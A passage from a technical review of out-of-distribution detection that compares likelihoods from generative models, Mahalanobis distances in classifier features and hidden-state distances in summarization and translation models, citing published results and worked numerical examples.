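In the earlier example of data with half the model's standard deviation in 3,072 dimensions, g is 1,152 and s² is 1,632. Ranking by likelihood would put at least 99.8% of pairs in the wrong order, although the model describes its own data perfectly.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. They take the success of their outlier test as a sign that likelihood-based detection can fail even when the model is not badly calibrated.

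Zhang and colleagues think the image models are wrong. In the Gaussian example, the true distribution has high density near its centre. For typicality to explain the house numbers in the same way, the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would have to give house numbers high density but a tiny total probability. They find this implausible, since nobody would expect a house number to turn up among pictures of animals and vehicles, however many one collected.

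The error could be tiny. Suppose that a million familiar images are equally probable and that 100 unfamiliar images are impossible. A model that wrongly assigns 0.01% of the probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than it gives each familiar image. Its average negative log-likelihood on familiar data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and it generates an unfamiliar image about once in 10,000 samples. A model can therefore do very well on the usual measures and still rank every unfamiliar image above every familiar one.

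This works only if the unfamiliar images occupy much less space than the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues consider that plausible for house numbers and digits, because there are far more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) similarly describes the failures as high density in a region so small that its total probability is negligible. It attributes the small volume to simpler images varying in fewer independent directions, which would explain why the reversal occurs only when the unfamiliar data are simpler.

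A PixelCNN++ can also learn to avoid the error. Zhang and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits. Its AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. However, like the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to separate two datasets, the model had to see the unfamiliar images in training.

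Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the assumption that the two sources are completely separate. Adding slight Gaussian noise to the pixels would make every image possible under both, but a perfect model could still rank a house number far below the photographs. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 0.1 in every pixel value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would then give the house number a penalty of about 154,000 nats, against about 1,500 for an ordinary noisy photograph.

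For these image pairs, estimation error therefore seems the better explanation of why the unfamiliar images have high density at all. Entropy and volume help explain which unfamiliar images the model gives too much density. The success of typicality tests is consistent with both explanations. If models mistakenly give simple pictures too much density, flagging unusually high likelihoods will catch those pictures whether or not the true distribution includes them. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that their test usually worked worse when they estimated entropy from the model's own samples, as the definition requires, than when they used training images, although the two estimates would agree if the model were perfect.

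Questions that a language model cannot answer, however, do not come from a separate source. A question about a village schoolteacher is ordinary text that could well have appeared in the training data, so a perfect model of text should give it a positive probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that when two distributions overlap in this way, no test can separate them perfectly. They also found that a less accurate model can be a better detector. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second, cruder Glow on its samples. The cruder model detected photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true distribution.

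Density also varies widely within a single source. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports log-probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet test images under a newer kind of generative model. The log-probabilities formed two separate peaks because the greyscale photographs had much higher probabilities than the colour ones. A test that flags unusually high likelihoods could easily reject the greyscale photographs, even though they belong to ImageNet as much as any others.

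### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even to a perfectly estimated density, because density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a fleet of cars is spread evenly between 10 and 50 miles per gallon, so that every value in this range is equally dense. Recording gallons per mile instead keeps the same information, but the density at 50 miles per gallon is now 25 times that at 10, because the economical cars crowd together at the low end of the new scale.

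In general, the new density is the old density divided by how much the change of coordinates f stretches the space around the point:

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

With many coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives takes the place of f′(x).

Setting f to the cumulative distribution function F removes all differences in density. F(x) is the share of the distribution below x, and its slope at x is the density p(x), so every point's new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1. In the earlier example of adult height, 170 cm was 90 times as dense as 200 cm. As percentiles, these heights are 50 and 99.87, and they have the same density. The typicality test fails too, because every point now has the average log-density. The same method works in many dimensions if one transforms each coordinate using its conditional distribution given the ones before it.

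Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for almost any assignment of positive scores to points, there are coordinates in which the densities equal those scores. Only one coordinate has to change, even if there are thousands. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow turned its training data into a perfect Gaussian, that alone would not determine which inputs ended up near the centre.

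They give an example with pixels. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would notice the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours with 1,000 times the volume of the white range, so black and white have the same density, and a density score flags only the dark grey.

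Their argument assumes that a good detector with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates. appliedAI TransferLab reports that reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Zhang and colleagues add that no invertible change of coordinates can make an impossible input possible, so a perfect density would still detect inputs from a completely separate source.

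The argument also does not apply directly to text, because the probability of a sequence of tokens does not depend on coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh note that text probabilities still depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to split words into tokens. But the argument applies in full to the densities of hidden states, because hidden states are lists of continuous numbers. Mahalanobis distance removes some of this dependence on coordinates. Stretching or rotating the whole space does not change the distance if one refits the reference distribution, but bending the space can change which points look far away.

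### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Zhang and colleagues use a biased coin to argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. The coin lands heads 75% of the time, so a typical series of 100 tosses has about 75 heads. A series of 100 heads is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular series with 75 heads. Replacing one of those series in the typical set with the series of 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so they see no reason for a detector to prefer the original.

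Most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads in a row, and rightly, because two-headed coins exist and would produce this result every time. The suspicion depends on there being a second possible source that would explain the result much better than a fair coin.

Li and colleagues make this comparison explicit. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from another source are:

P(other source | x) / P(training source | x) = [p(x | other source) / p(x)] × prior odds

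Here p(x) is the density under the training source, which is all that a density score measures. It leaves out the numerator.

In their example, the training data follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or N(0,1), and the other source is N(2,1). The other source's density divided by the training density is e^(2x − 2). The points −3 and 3 get the same density score under the training source, but this ratio is about 55 at 3 and about 0.0003 at −3. If both sources are equally common, a value of 3 almost certainly came from the other source, and a value of −3 from the training source.

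A perfect model of the training data has an AUROC of 0.855 here. A model centred on −10 fits the training data very poorly, but its AUROC is 0.921 because it assigns lower density to larger values. Li and colleagues show that detection is best as the centre moves towards minus infinity. This works only because the other source lies to the right of the training data. If the other source were N(−2,1), the model centred on −10 would have an AUROC of 0.08.

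The ratio also avoids the problem with coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels out. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but point out that they require an explicit guess about how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. Using density alone implicitly assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over whichever coordinates one uses.

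### Choosing a useful representation

Density may still work in a particular representation. Le Lan and Dinh use transformations to prove that there is no general guarantee, but they acknowledge that people rarely alter data to mislead a detector. If some features of an input separate familiar from unfamiliar cases well, density computed on those features may be good enough in practice. For example, the flow detected house numbers much better from a classifier's features than from pixels.

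Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the attributes that matter for the task. For example, a collection might be half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and ten equally common cat breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat. This difference does not help detect other animals, and a model that records only the species would do better.

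A representation that records only an animal's species cannot show that a dog's breed is unfamiliar. Similarly, hidden states that recorded only the type of question could not show that the model is missing a fact.

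## Distance in the feature space of image classifiers

An image classifier converts pixels into features, a shorter list of numbers, and predicts a class from them. A photograph of a dog should keep similar features if the dog moves slightly to the left, even though thousands of pixel values change. Distances between features may therefore reflect what a picture shows better than pixel likelihoods do. These distances catch many unfamiliar images that pixel likelihoods miss, but their success depends on which features the classifier learned. The classifier may also still classify an image correctly when it is far from the training data.

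### Mahalanobis distance

A classifier usually reports a probability for each class, and the highest of these, the softmax confidence, is the simplest measure of how sure it is. But an image can be unlike anything in the training data and still fall well on one side of the boundary between two classes, which gives it high confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore proposed measuring density among the features instead:

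1. Run the training images through the classifier and record their features, typically from the last layer before the output.
2. Average the features of each class c to find its centre, μ_c.
3. Measure how images vary around their own class centres, and pool the results into one covariance matrix, Σ.
4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features, z, to each centre, and keep the smallest:

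d²(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance method models each class as a Gaussian in feature space, with the same covariance for every class. The log-density under the nearest class is −½d² plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean, so a large distance means a low density.

For example, suppose a class has its centre at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second. If the axes are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared coordinate by its variance:

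Point (3, 0): 3²/4 = 2.25

Point (0, 1): 1²/0.04 = 25

The point (3, 0) is three times as far from the centre as (0, 1) by ordinary distance, but it scores only 2.25, compared with 25 for (0, 1), because the class varies so much in the direction of (3, 0). About a third of the class's own members score above 2.25, while only about four in a million score above 25. A detector using this score would flag an unfamiliar class near (0, 1) but miss one near (3, 0).

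The table gives the AUROC for detecting an unfamiliar class whose members all lie very close to one of these points. The last column is for a detector that is given the right axis and direction.

| Unfamiliar class near | Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary distance | Position along the right axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Neither Mahalanobis nor Euclidean distance is better in general. Mahalanobis distance works well if unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in directions where familiar images hardly vary, but Euclidean distance can work better if they differ in directions where familiar images vary a lot.

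Lee and colleagues' early results with Mahalanobis distance were impressive. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. Combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each input to reduce its distance raised the AUROC to 0.991. Pixel likelihoods from Glow had scored below 0.1 on the same pair of datasets.

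### Feature collapse

Training does not force a classifier to keep differences between images that it does not need to predict the labels. A classifier trained only to separate cats from trucks may learn to recognise fur but not what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and it may then give dogs the same features as cats. In this failure, called feature collapse, the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, so no distance between features can tell them apart.

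Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's planes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A person who had seen only planes, cats and trucks would surely notice that a dog was something new, but the training task did not require the network to represent what distinguishes dogs from cats.

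In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated the process in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, placing one point that had been far from both clouds on top of the training data.

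Their remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the features f should satisfy:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, where a and b are positive constants.

The lower limit stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The researchers approximated these limits with connections that carry each layer's input forward and a cap on how much each layer can stretch its input.

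They tested the idea on classifiers whose last stage is a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as inputs move away from its training data. One such classifier, SV-DKL, detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. Another, GPDNN, improved from 0.876 to 0.958. All four versions classified CIFAR-10 with at least 93% accuracy, so accuracy gave little indication of which ones had collapsed. But the constrained versions also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

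Preserving distances between inputs also has a drawback. A network that kept every difference between images would bring back the problems of measuring distance between pixels. For example, two photographs of the same dog can differ in more pixels than a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes earlier research on neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge on the class average late in ordinary training. It adds that training on images from a single domain causes an especially severe reduction in the number of directions in which features vary. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that deliberately pulling each class's features closer together made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Tighter clusters would help if unfamiliar images stayed outside them, but the training that tightens the clusters can also draw those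 images in.

### Subtracting a background distance

Even when the features contain a useful difference, hundreds of irrelevant directions can obscure it. Ren, Fort and colleagues examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), using a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. These two sets are much harder to tell apart than photographs and house numbers.

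The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over independent directions, where each direction contributes its squared coordinate divided by its variance. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger contributions than the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, the two datasets looked alike.

The remaining directions still add noise. Suppose there are 640 directions and unfamiliar images score 20 points higher on average in the first 120. If each direction's contribution to the score varies like the square of a standard Gaussian variable, the score from those 120 directions has a standard deviation of about 15, and the 20-point gap gives an AUROC of 0.82. Adding the other 520 directions raises the standard deviation to 36 without widening the gap, and the AUROC falls to 0.65.

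The researchers' correction follows the same logic as the likelihood ratios that some of them had developed earlier. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance = min_c [d²_c(z) − d²_0(z)]

Here d²_c is the squared distance to class c, and d²_0 is the squared distance to the background Gaussian. Along a direction unrelated to the classes, both Gaussians have nearly the same centre and variance, so its contributions to the two distances cancel out. Subtracting d²_0 raised the AUROC in the CIFAR-100 test from 0.750 to 0.811. The method depends on the classes differing from the background. With only one class, the two Gaussians would be identical and every input would score zero.

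Relative distance helped most when the classifier had not learned features specifically for the task. The table shows AUROCs for detecting CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set. The vision transformer (ViT) was first trained on a large collection of other images (pretraining), and the researchers then trained one version further on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
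|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained only on CIFAR-100 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| ViT, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT, pretrained and then trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

Further training on the familiar classes made plain distance slightly better than relative distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training removed many of the irrelevant features that the subtraction in relative distance would otherwise have cancelled.

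But plain distance can become worse at detecting inputs from outside the known classes even as training improves the classifier. On the bacterial DNA test described earlier, plain distance's AUROC reached 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while the classifier's accuracy on new sequences from known classes rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and finished at 0.690.

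### How much a perfect choice of features would help

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error occurs because the features don't capture the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images, and how much occurs because the distance doesn't use differences that the features do capture. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, the texture collection and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside those 1,000.

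They first trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested it on held-out examples. They attributed its remaining errors to indistinguishable features. They then found the main directions in which the combined features varied, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. The improvement over the full distance measures the harm done by irrelevant features. For example, if the full distance had an AUROC of 0.75, the best selection 0.87 and the oracle 0.90, irrelevant features would account for 12 points of error, indistinguishable features for 10, and other causes for 3.

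Selecting the best directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Their features contained much of the necessary information, but the detector had no way to identify which directions held it.

Selecting the directions required examples of the images to be detected, and the selection did not transfer to other image sets. With the smaller vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made textures and iNaturalist images considerably harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which estimates the relevant directions from familiar data alone, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD and sometimes made detection worse.

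The oracle is only an estimate of the best possible detector. Because it is linear, it could miss differences that a curved boundary would capture, so some of the features that Li and colleagues count as indistinguishable may be distinguishable. In that case, even more of the errors of Mahalanobis distance would be avoidable, but only for someone who already has labelled examples of the unfamiliar images.

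*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. A linear classifier trained with labels separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.953. Without labels, the better of Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest training examples reached only 0.635. CIFAR-100's narrow categories cover much of the same subject matter as CIFAR-10's broad ones, so the features of CIFAR-10 images fell among those of CIFAR-100 images.

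Some apparent failures come from errors in the tests. Balachandran found that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of just 0.555 for detecting memos among scanned documents, because the test counted memos as unfamiliar even though the classifier had trained on them. When Balachandran retrained the classifier without the memos, the AUROC rose to 0.937. This kind of error doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result with dogs, which were absent from the training data.

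### A worse fit can detect more

Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis method does, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The model fit new images from familiar classes less and less well, yet its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. If Mahalanobis distance failed because its Gaussians described the features badly, detection should have worsened as the fit did.

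The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Setting both variances to 1, instead of 4 and 0.04, lowers the average log-likelihood of the familiar points from −1.9 to −3.9. But it raises the AUROC for the unfamiliar class near (3, 0) from 0.68 to 0.87, because the score no longer scales down differences along the wide axis.

Balachandran found more evidence for this explanation using different features, which record how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. In the cases examined, 86% to 94% of the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance, where Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight. Moving the covariance towards the identity improved detection in most cases, by up to 0.08 in AUROC, but made it slightly worse in a minority.

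The directions in which features vary least are sometimes the most useful for detection. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the distance for several models using only the directions with the most variation or only those with the least. One pretrained vision transformer achieved its best detection mainly with the low-variation directions. Always giving more weight to the high-variation directions would therefore improve some detectors and damage others.

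### What pretraining and rescaling can fix

Defenders of feature distances can point out that many of the failures involve narrowly trained classifiers. A network trained on thousands of categories is more likely to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the pretrained vision transformer with further training had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.749 for the network trained only on CIFAR-100.

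Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining usually helps. They compared 54 models and found that softmax confidence generally became better at detecting unfamiliar images as accuracy on ImageNet rose. Among the most accurate models, the choice of pretraining data made a larger difference. Models were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images when their pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those images came from.

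That improvement is a problem for anyone who wants to detect what a model does not know. Those models could recognise the images as outside the 1,000 familiar categories partly because they had already learned about the categories the images came from. An input can therefore count as unfamiliar even though the model knows a great deal about it.

Scale has not removed the underlying problem either. Li and colleagues tested 12 models of different sizes, including ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, which they attribute to indistinguishable features. The best of six common scores was well below the oracle, and selecting the right directions would have closed much of that gap.

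Müller and Hein (2025) tried to correct the distance itself in *Mahalanobis++*. They found that feature vectors varied in length much more than the fitted Gaussians would predict. In SwinV2-B, a strong classifier, images with short feature vectors received low distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce weak activations and thus short vectors, so the detector classified them as familiar. Pixel likelihoods also led to plain images being classified as familiar, but for a different reason.

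The correction divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class centres, covariance and distances. On 17 simple tests with artificial images such as noise and plain colours, Mahalanobis distance with SwinV2-B failed ten before the correction and none after it. On NINCO, a dataset of photographs that researchers had checked to exclude familiar categories, the share of images wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

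Müller and Hein attribute the gains to a better Gaussian fit, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a worse fit improved detection. But Müller and Hein removed a misleading property of the features and then refitted the Gaussians, while Li and colleagues kept the features and changed how much weight each direction received. Both changes can help, so the quality of the fit alone is a poor guide to detection performance.

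Janiak and colleagues generalized the correction by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 gives Müller and Hein's method. The best value varied widely between models and between unfamiliar datasets. The team developed a rule that chooses β for each model using only familiar images, based on how the features spread out locally and within classes.

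The table shows how often each method mistook unfamiliar images for familiar ones when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. ImageNet is the familiar set. The figures are averages over five unfamiliar datasets, and lower is better.

| Score | Müller and Hein, 44 models | Janiak and colleagues, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
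| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, β = 1 | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, β = 1 | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| Mahalanobis, β chosen per model | Not tested | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, β chosen per model | Not tested | 35.8% |

These are improvements, and the best model in Müller and Hein's comparison accepted only 17.7% of unfamiliar images, but an average of 35% is still high. If 100 of 1,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector with this error rate would miss 35 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 familiar images.

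Rescaling also cannot separate images that the classifier never learned to tell apart. If images of a dog and a cat have the same feature vector, they will still have the same vector after rescaling changes its length. When the vectors differ, rescaling doesn't show which directions will matter for the next kind of unfamiliar image.

### Unusual images and wrong diagnoses

All of these tests check whether an image is unfamiliar. A hospital would also want to know whether the diagnosis is wrong. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) compared the same scores on both tasks.

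The researchers sorted photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of breasts by whether they contained an artefact irrelevant to the diagnosis, which was a ruler in the skin photographs and an annotation in the ultrasound images. They trained two classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, on 90% of the images without artefacts and kept the other 10% for testing. The 478 images with artefacts, 250 of skin and 228 of breasts, served as the unfamiliar set. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points and tested 16 scores, 12 based on the classifier's output and four on its internal features.

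The table compares the average AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence.

| Images and classifier | Detecting artefacts: Mahalanobis | Detecting artefacts: softmax | Detecting wrong diagnoses: Mahalanobis | Detecting wrong diagnoses: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.769 | 0.493 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.527 | 0.663 |
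| Breast, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.624 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at detecting rulers and annotations, but softmax confidence was better at detecting wrong diagnoses in all four cases, though the difference was negligible for ResNet18 on skin images. On breast images, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at detecting errors, and softmax confidence was not very good either.

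The researchers measured these distances in an early layer, where rulers and similar artefacts are easiest to detect. This could have made the distances worse at predicting mistakes, because early layers mostly represent simple visual patterns. But the researchers report that feature-based scores were still worse predictors of mistakes whichever layer they used.

A ruler can make an image of a mole look unusual without changing the diagnosis, and a classifier can misdiagnose a mole in an ordinary image. Kamoi and Kobayashi's *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) had already argued that the method succeeds at detecting anomalies because it uses information that is not useful for classification. This would explain why it detects rulers but not diagnostic errors. The result also fits a broader comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure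 Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), which found that a simple softmax score was the best method overall for detecting image classifiers' failures.

To see how the artefacts affected diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited all 478 images, covering each artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same picture. Some diagnoses were right only when the artefact was present. Discarding predictions with low softmax confidence raised accuracy, but a larger share of the remaining predictions on images with artefacts were right only because of the artefact. Discarding images with high Mahalanobis distances removed more of the unusual images, but sometimes left the remaining diagnoses less accurate than before. Applying both filters gave the most trustworthy predictions, though it also rejected more images.

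## Detecting unfamiliar text in summarization and translation

Distances between hidden states had some of their best early results on text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested them on a summarization model and a translation model. The distances usually detected unfamiliar text much better than the models' output probabilities. They were far less useful for judging the quality of individual summaries and translations, where they helped most when combined with those probabilities.

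### Scoring the input and the output

The summarizer was PEGASUS, a language model that the researchers trained further on BBC news articles paired with very short summaries. They tested it on news from CNN, the Daily Mail and Newsroom, a collection of articles from 38 publishers. They also tested it on Reddit stories, forum conversations and chat dialogues. The translator was a smaller model trained on English and French sentence pairs. Its unfamiliar test sets included legal, medical and computing texts, the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments.

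Both models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output one token at a time. For both the encoder and the decoder, the researchers averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens, giving one vector per input and one per output. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from each input vector to a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs, and from each output vector to one fitted to the human-written outputs. For the relative distances, they subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to general web text.

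Agnimo and colleagues point out that the subtraction gives a low relative distance to text that is far from both the task data and the background data, so the score can miss such text.

The main alternative was perplexity, a version of sequence probability that adjusts for length. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two tokens of an output, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

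The table gives the summarizer's AUROCs for telling each unfamiliar set from new BBC articles.

| Unfamiliar set | Perplexity | Input distance | Relative input distance | Output distance | Relative output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
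| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perhaps partly because a model can be confident in a useless output. For a story about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, the summarizer produced "All images are copyrighted", which human raters gave the lowest possible score. Ren and colleagues describe this as a common failure on CNN articles. Perplexity can also be high for a familiar article, because there are many good ways to summarize it.

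In translation, the AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.343 to 0.657. The relative input distance scored at least 0.798 on every set except the legal texts, where it scored 0.389.

### Deciding which outputs to keep

Refusing every unfamiliar text would waste many good outputs. Human raters scored summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which they tried to predict the quality of each output and discard the worst.

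They measured agreement between a score and quality with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Guessing would give 0. The table shows the results for translation, where BLEURT, an automatic measure, rated quality from 0 to 1. A positive τ means a lower distance or perplexity went with a better translation.

| Test sentences | AUROC for detection, relative input distance | Average quality | τ within the set, distance | τ within the set, perplexity |
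|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences from the training source | Not applicable | 0.674 | 0.147 | 0.309 |
| Legal | 0.389 | 0.781 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.091 | 0.337 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.643 | 0.013 | 0.224 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 | 0.083 | 0.341 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 | −0.071 | 0.222 |
| Computing | 0.959 | 0.588 | −0.060 | 0.225 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.098 | 0.227 |

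Distance distinguished medical sentences from familiar ones in 84% of pairs. But when both sentences in a pair were medical, the one with the smaller distance had the better translation only 51% of the time, compared with 61% for perplexity. Likewise, distance could show that a news summarizer was given a medical text without showing whether the summary is correct.

Even when a whole test set looks unfamiliar, the model may translate it well. The 2014 news sentences looked unfamiliar, yet the model translated them better than new sentences from the same source as its training data. The legal sentences looked more familiar than those new sentences and had the best translations of any test set. They also shared the most vocabulary with the training data.

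Across sets, however, a larger distance usually went with worse translations. Pooling sets can therefore make it look as if distance predicts the quality of individual outputs better than it does. For summaries, the relative input distance had a τ of 0.336 when the researchers pooled four sets, but only −0.033 to 0.133 within individual sets. Most of the pooled figure therefore reflects differences between the sets.

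Output distances did better within some sets. For summaries of chat dialogues, the relative output distance had a τ of 0.314, against 0.068 for perplexity, based on only 100 rated summaries. The researchers suggest that bad summaries with repeated or irrelevant text look very different from the reference summaries. A fluent summary with one wrong date would probably be harder to catch. On familiar BBC articles, the relative output distance had a τ of 0.053, against 0.256 for perplexity.

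Because perplexity worked better on familiar text and distance helped identify the sets with poor outputs, Ren and colleagues combined them. The simpler of their two methods adds each output's percentile ranks on the two scores. Suppose one summary ranks at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance, while another ranks at the 60th and 30th. Their sums are 115 and 90, so the system discards the first summary sooner, although perplexity alone would have reversed that order.

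For the pooled summaries, the combination had a τ of 0.415, compared with 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for relative output distance. For translations, its τ was 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity and 0.195 for relative input distance. That was slightly better than COMET (0.336), a separate network trained on human ratings of translations. The practical gains were modest. Compared with perplexity alone, the combination increased the area under the curve of average quality against the share of outputs discarded by about 4% for summaries and 3% for translations.

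The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate the encoder's vectors for BBC articles from those for general web text. It was the best detector of unfamiliar text, with an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it was worse than perplexity at choosing which summaries to keep. Its scores for other news overlapped heavily with its scores for chats and Reddit stories, so it hardly distinguished articles the model could summarize fairly well from texts it usually summarized badly.

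### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Text can be unfamiliar in its background features, such as style or genre, or in its semantic features, which help to predict the correct label. Arora, Huang and He (2021) drew this distinction in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. In a film review, "movie" is a background feature and "best" is a semantic one. Book reviews differ from film reviews mostly in background features, while a news article on a topic absent from the training data differs in semantic features.

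They compared two signals. One was the perplexity of the input under GPT-2, a language model they had trained further on the familiar texts. This measures how unusual the input is, unlike the perplexity of a summary. The other was the softmax confidence of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained as a classifier.

If the background b is independent of both the semantic features s and the label y, it cancels out of an ideal classifier's prediction:

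p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)] = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s)

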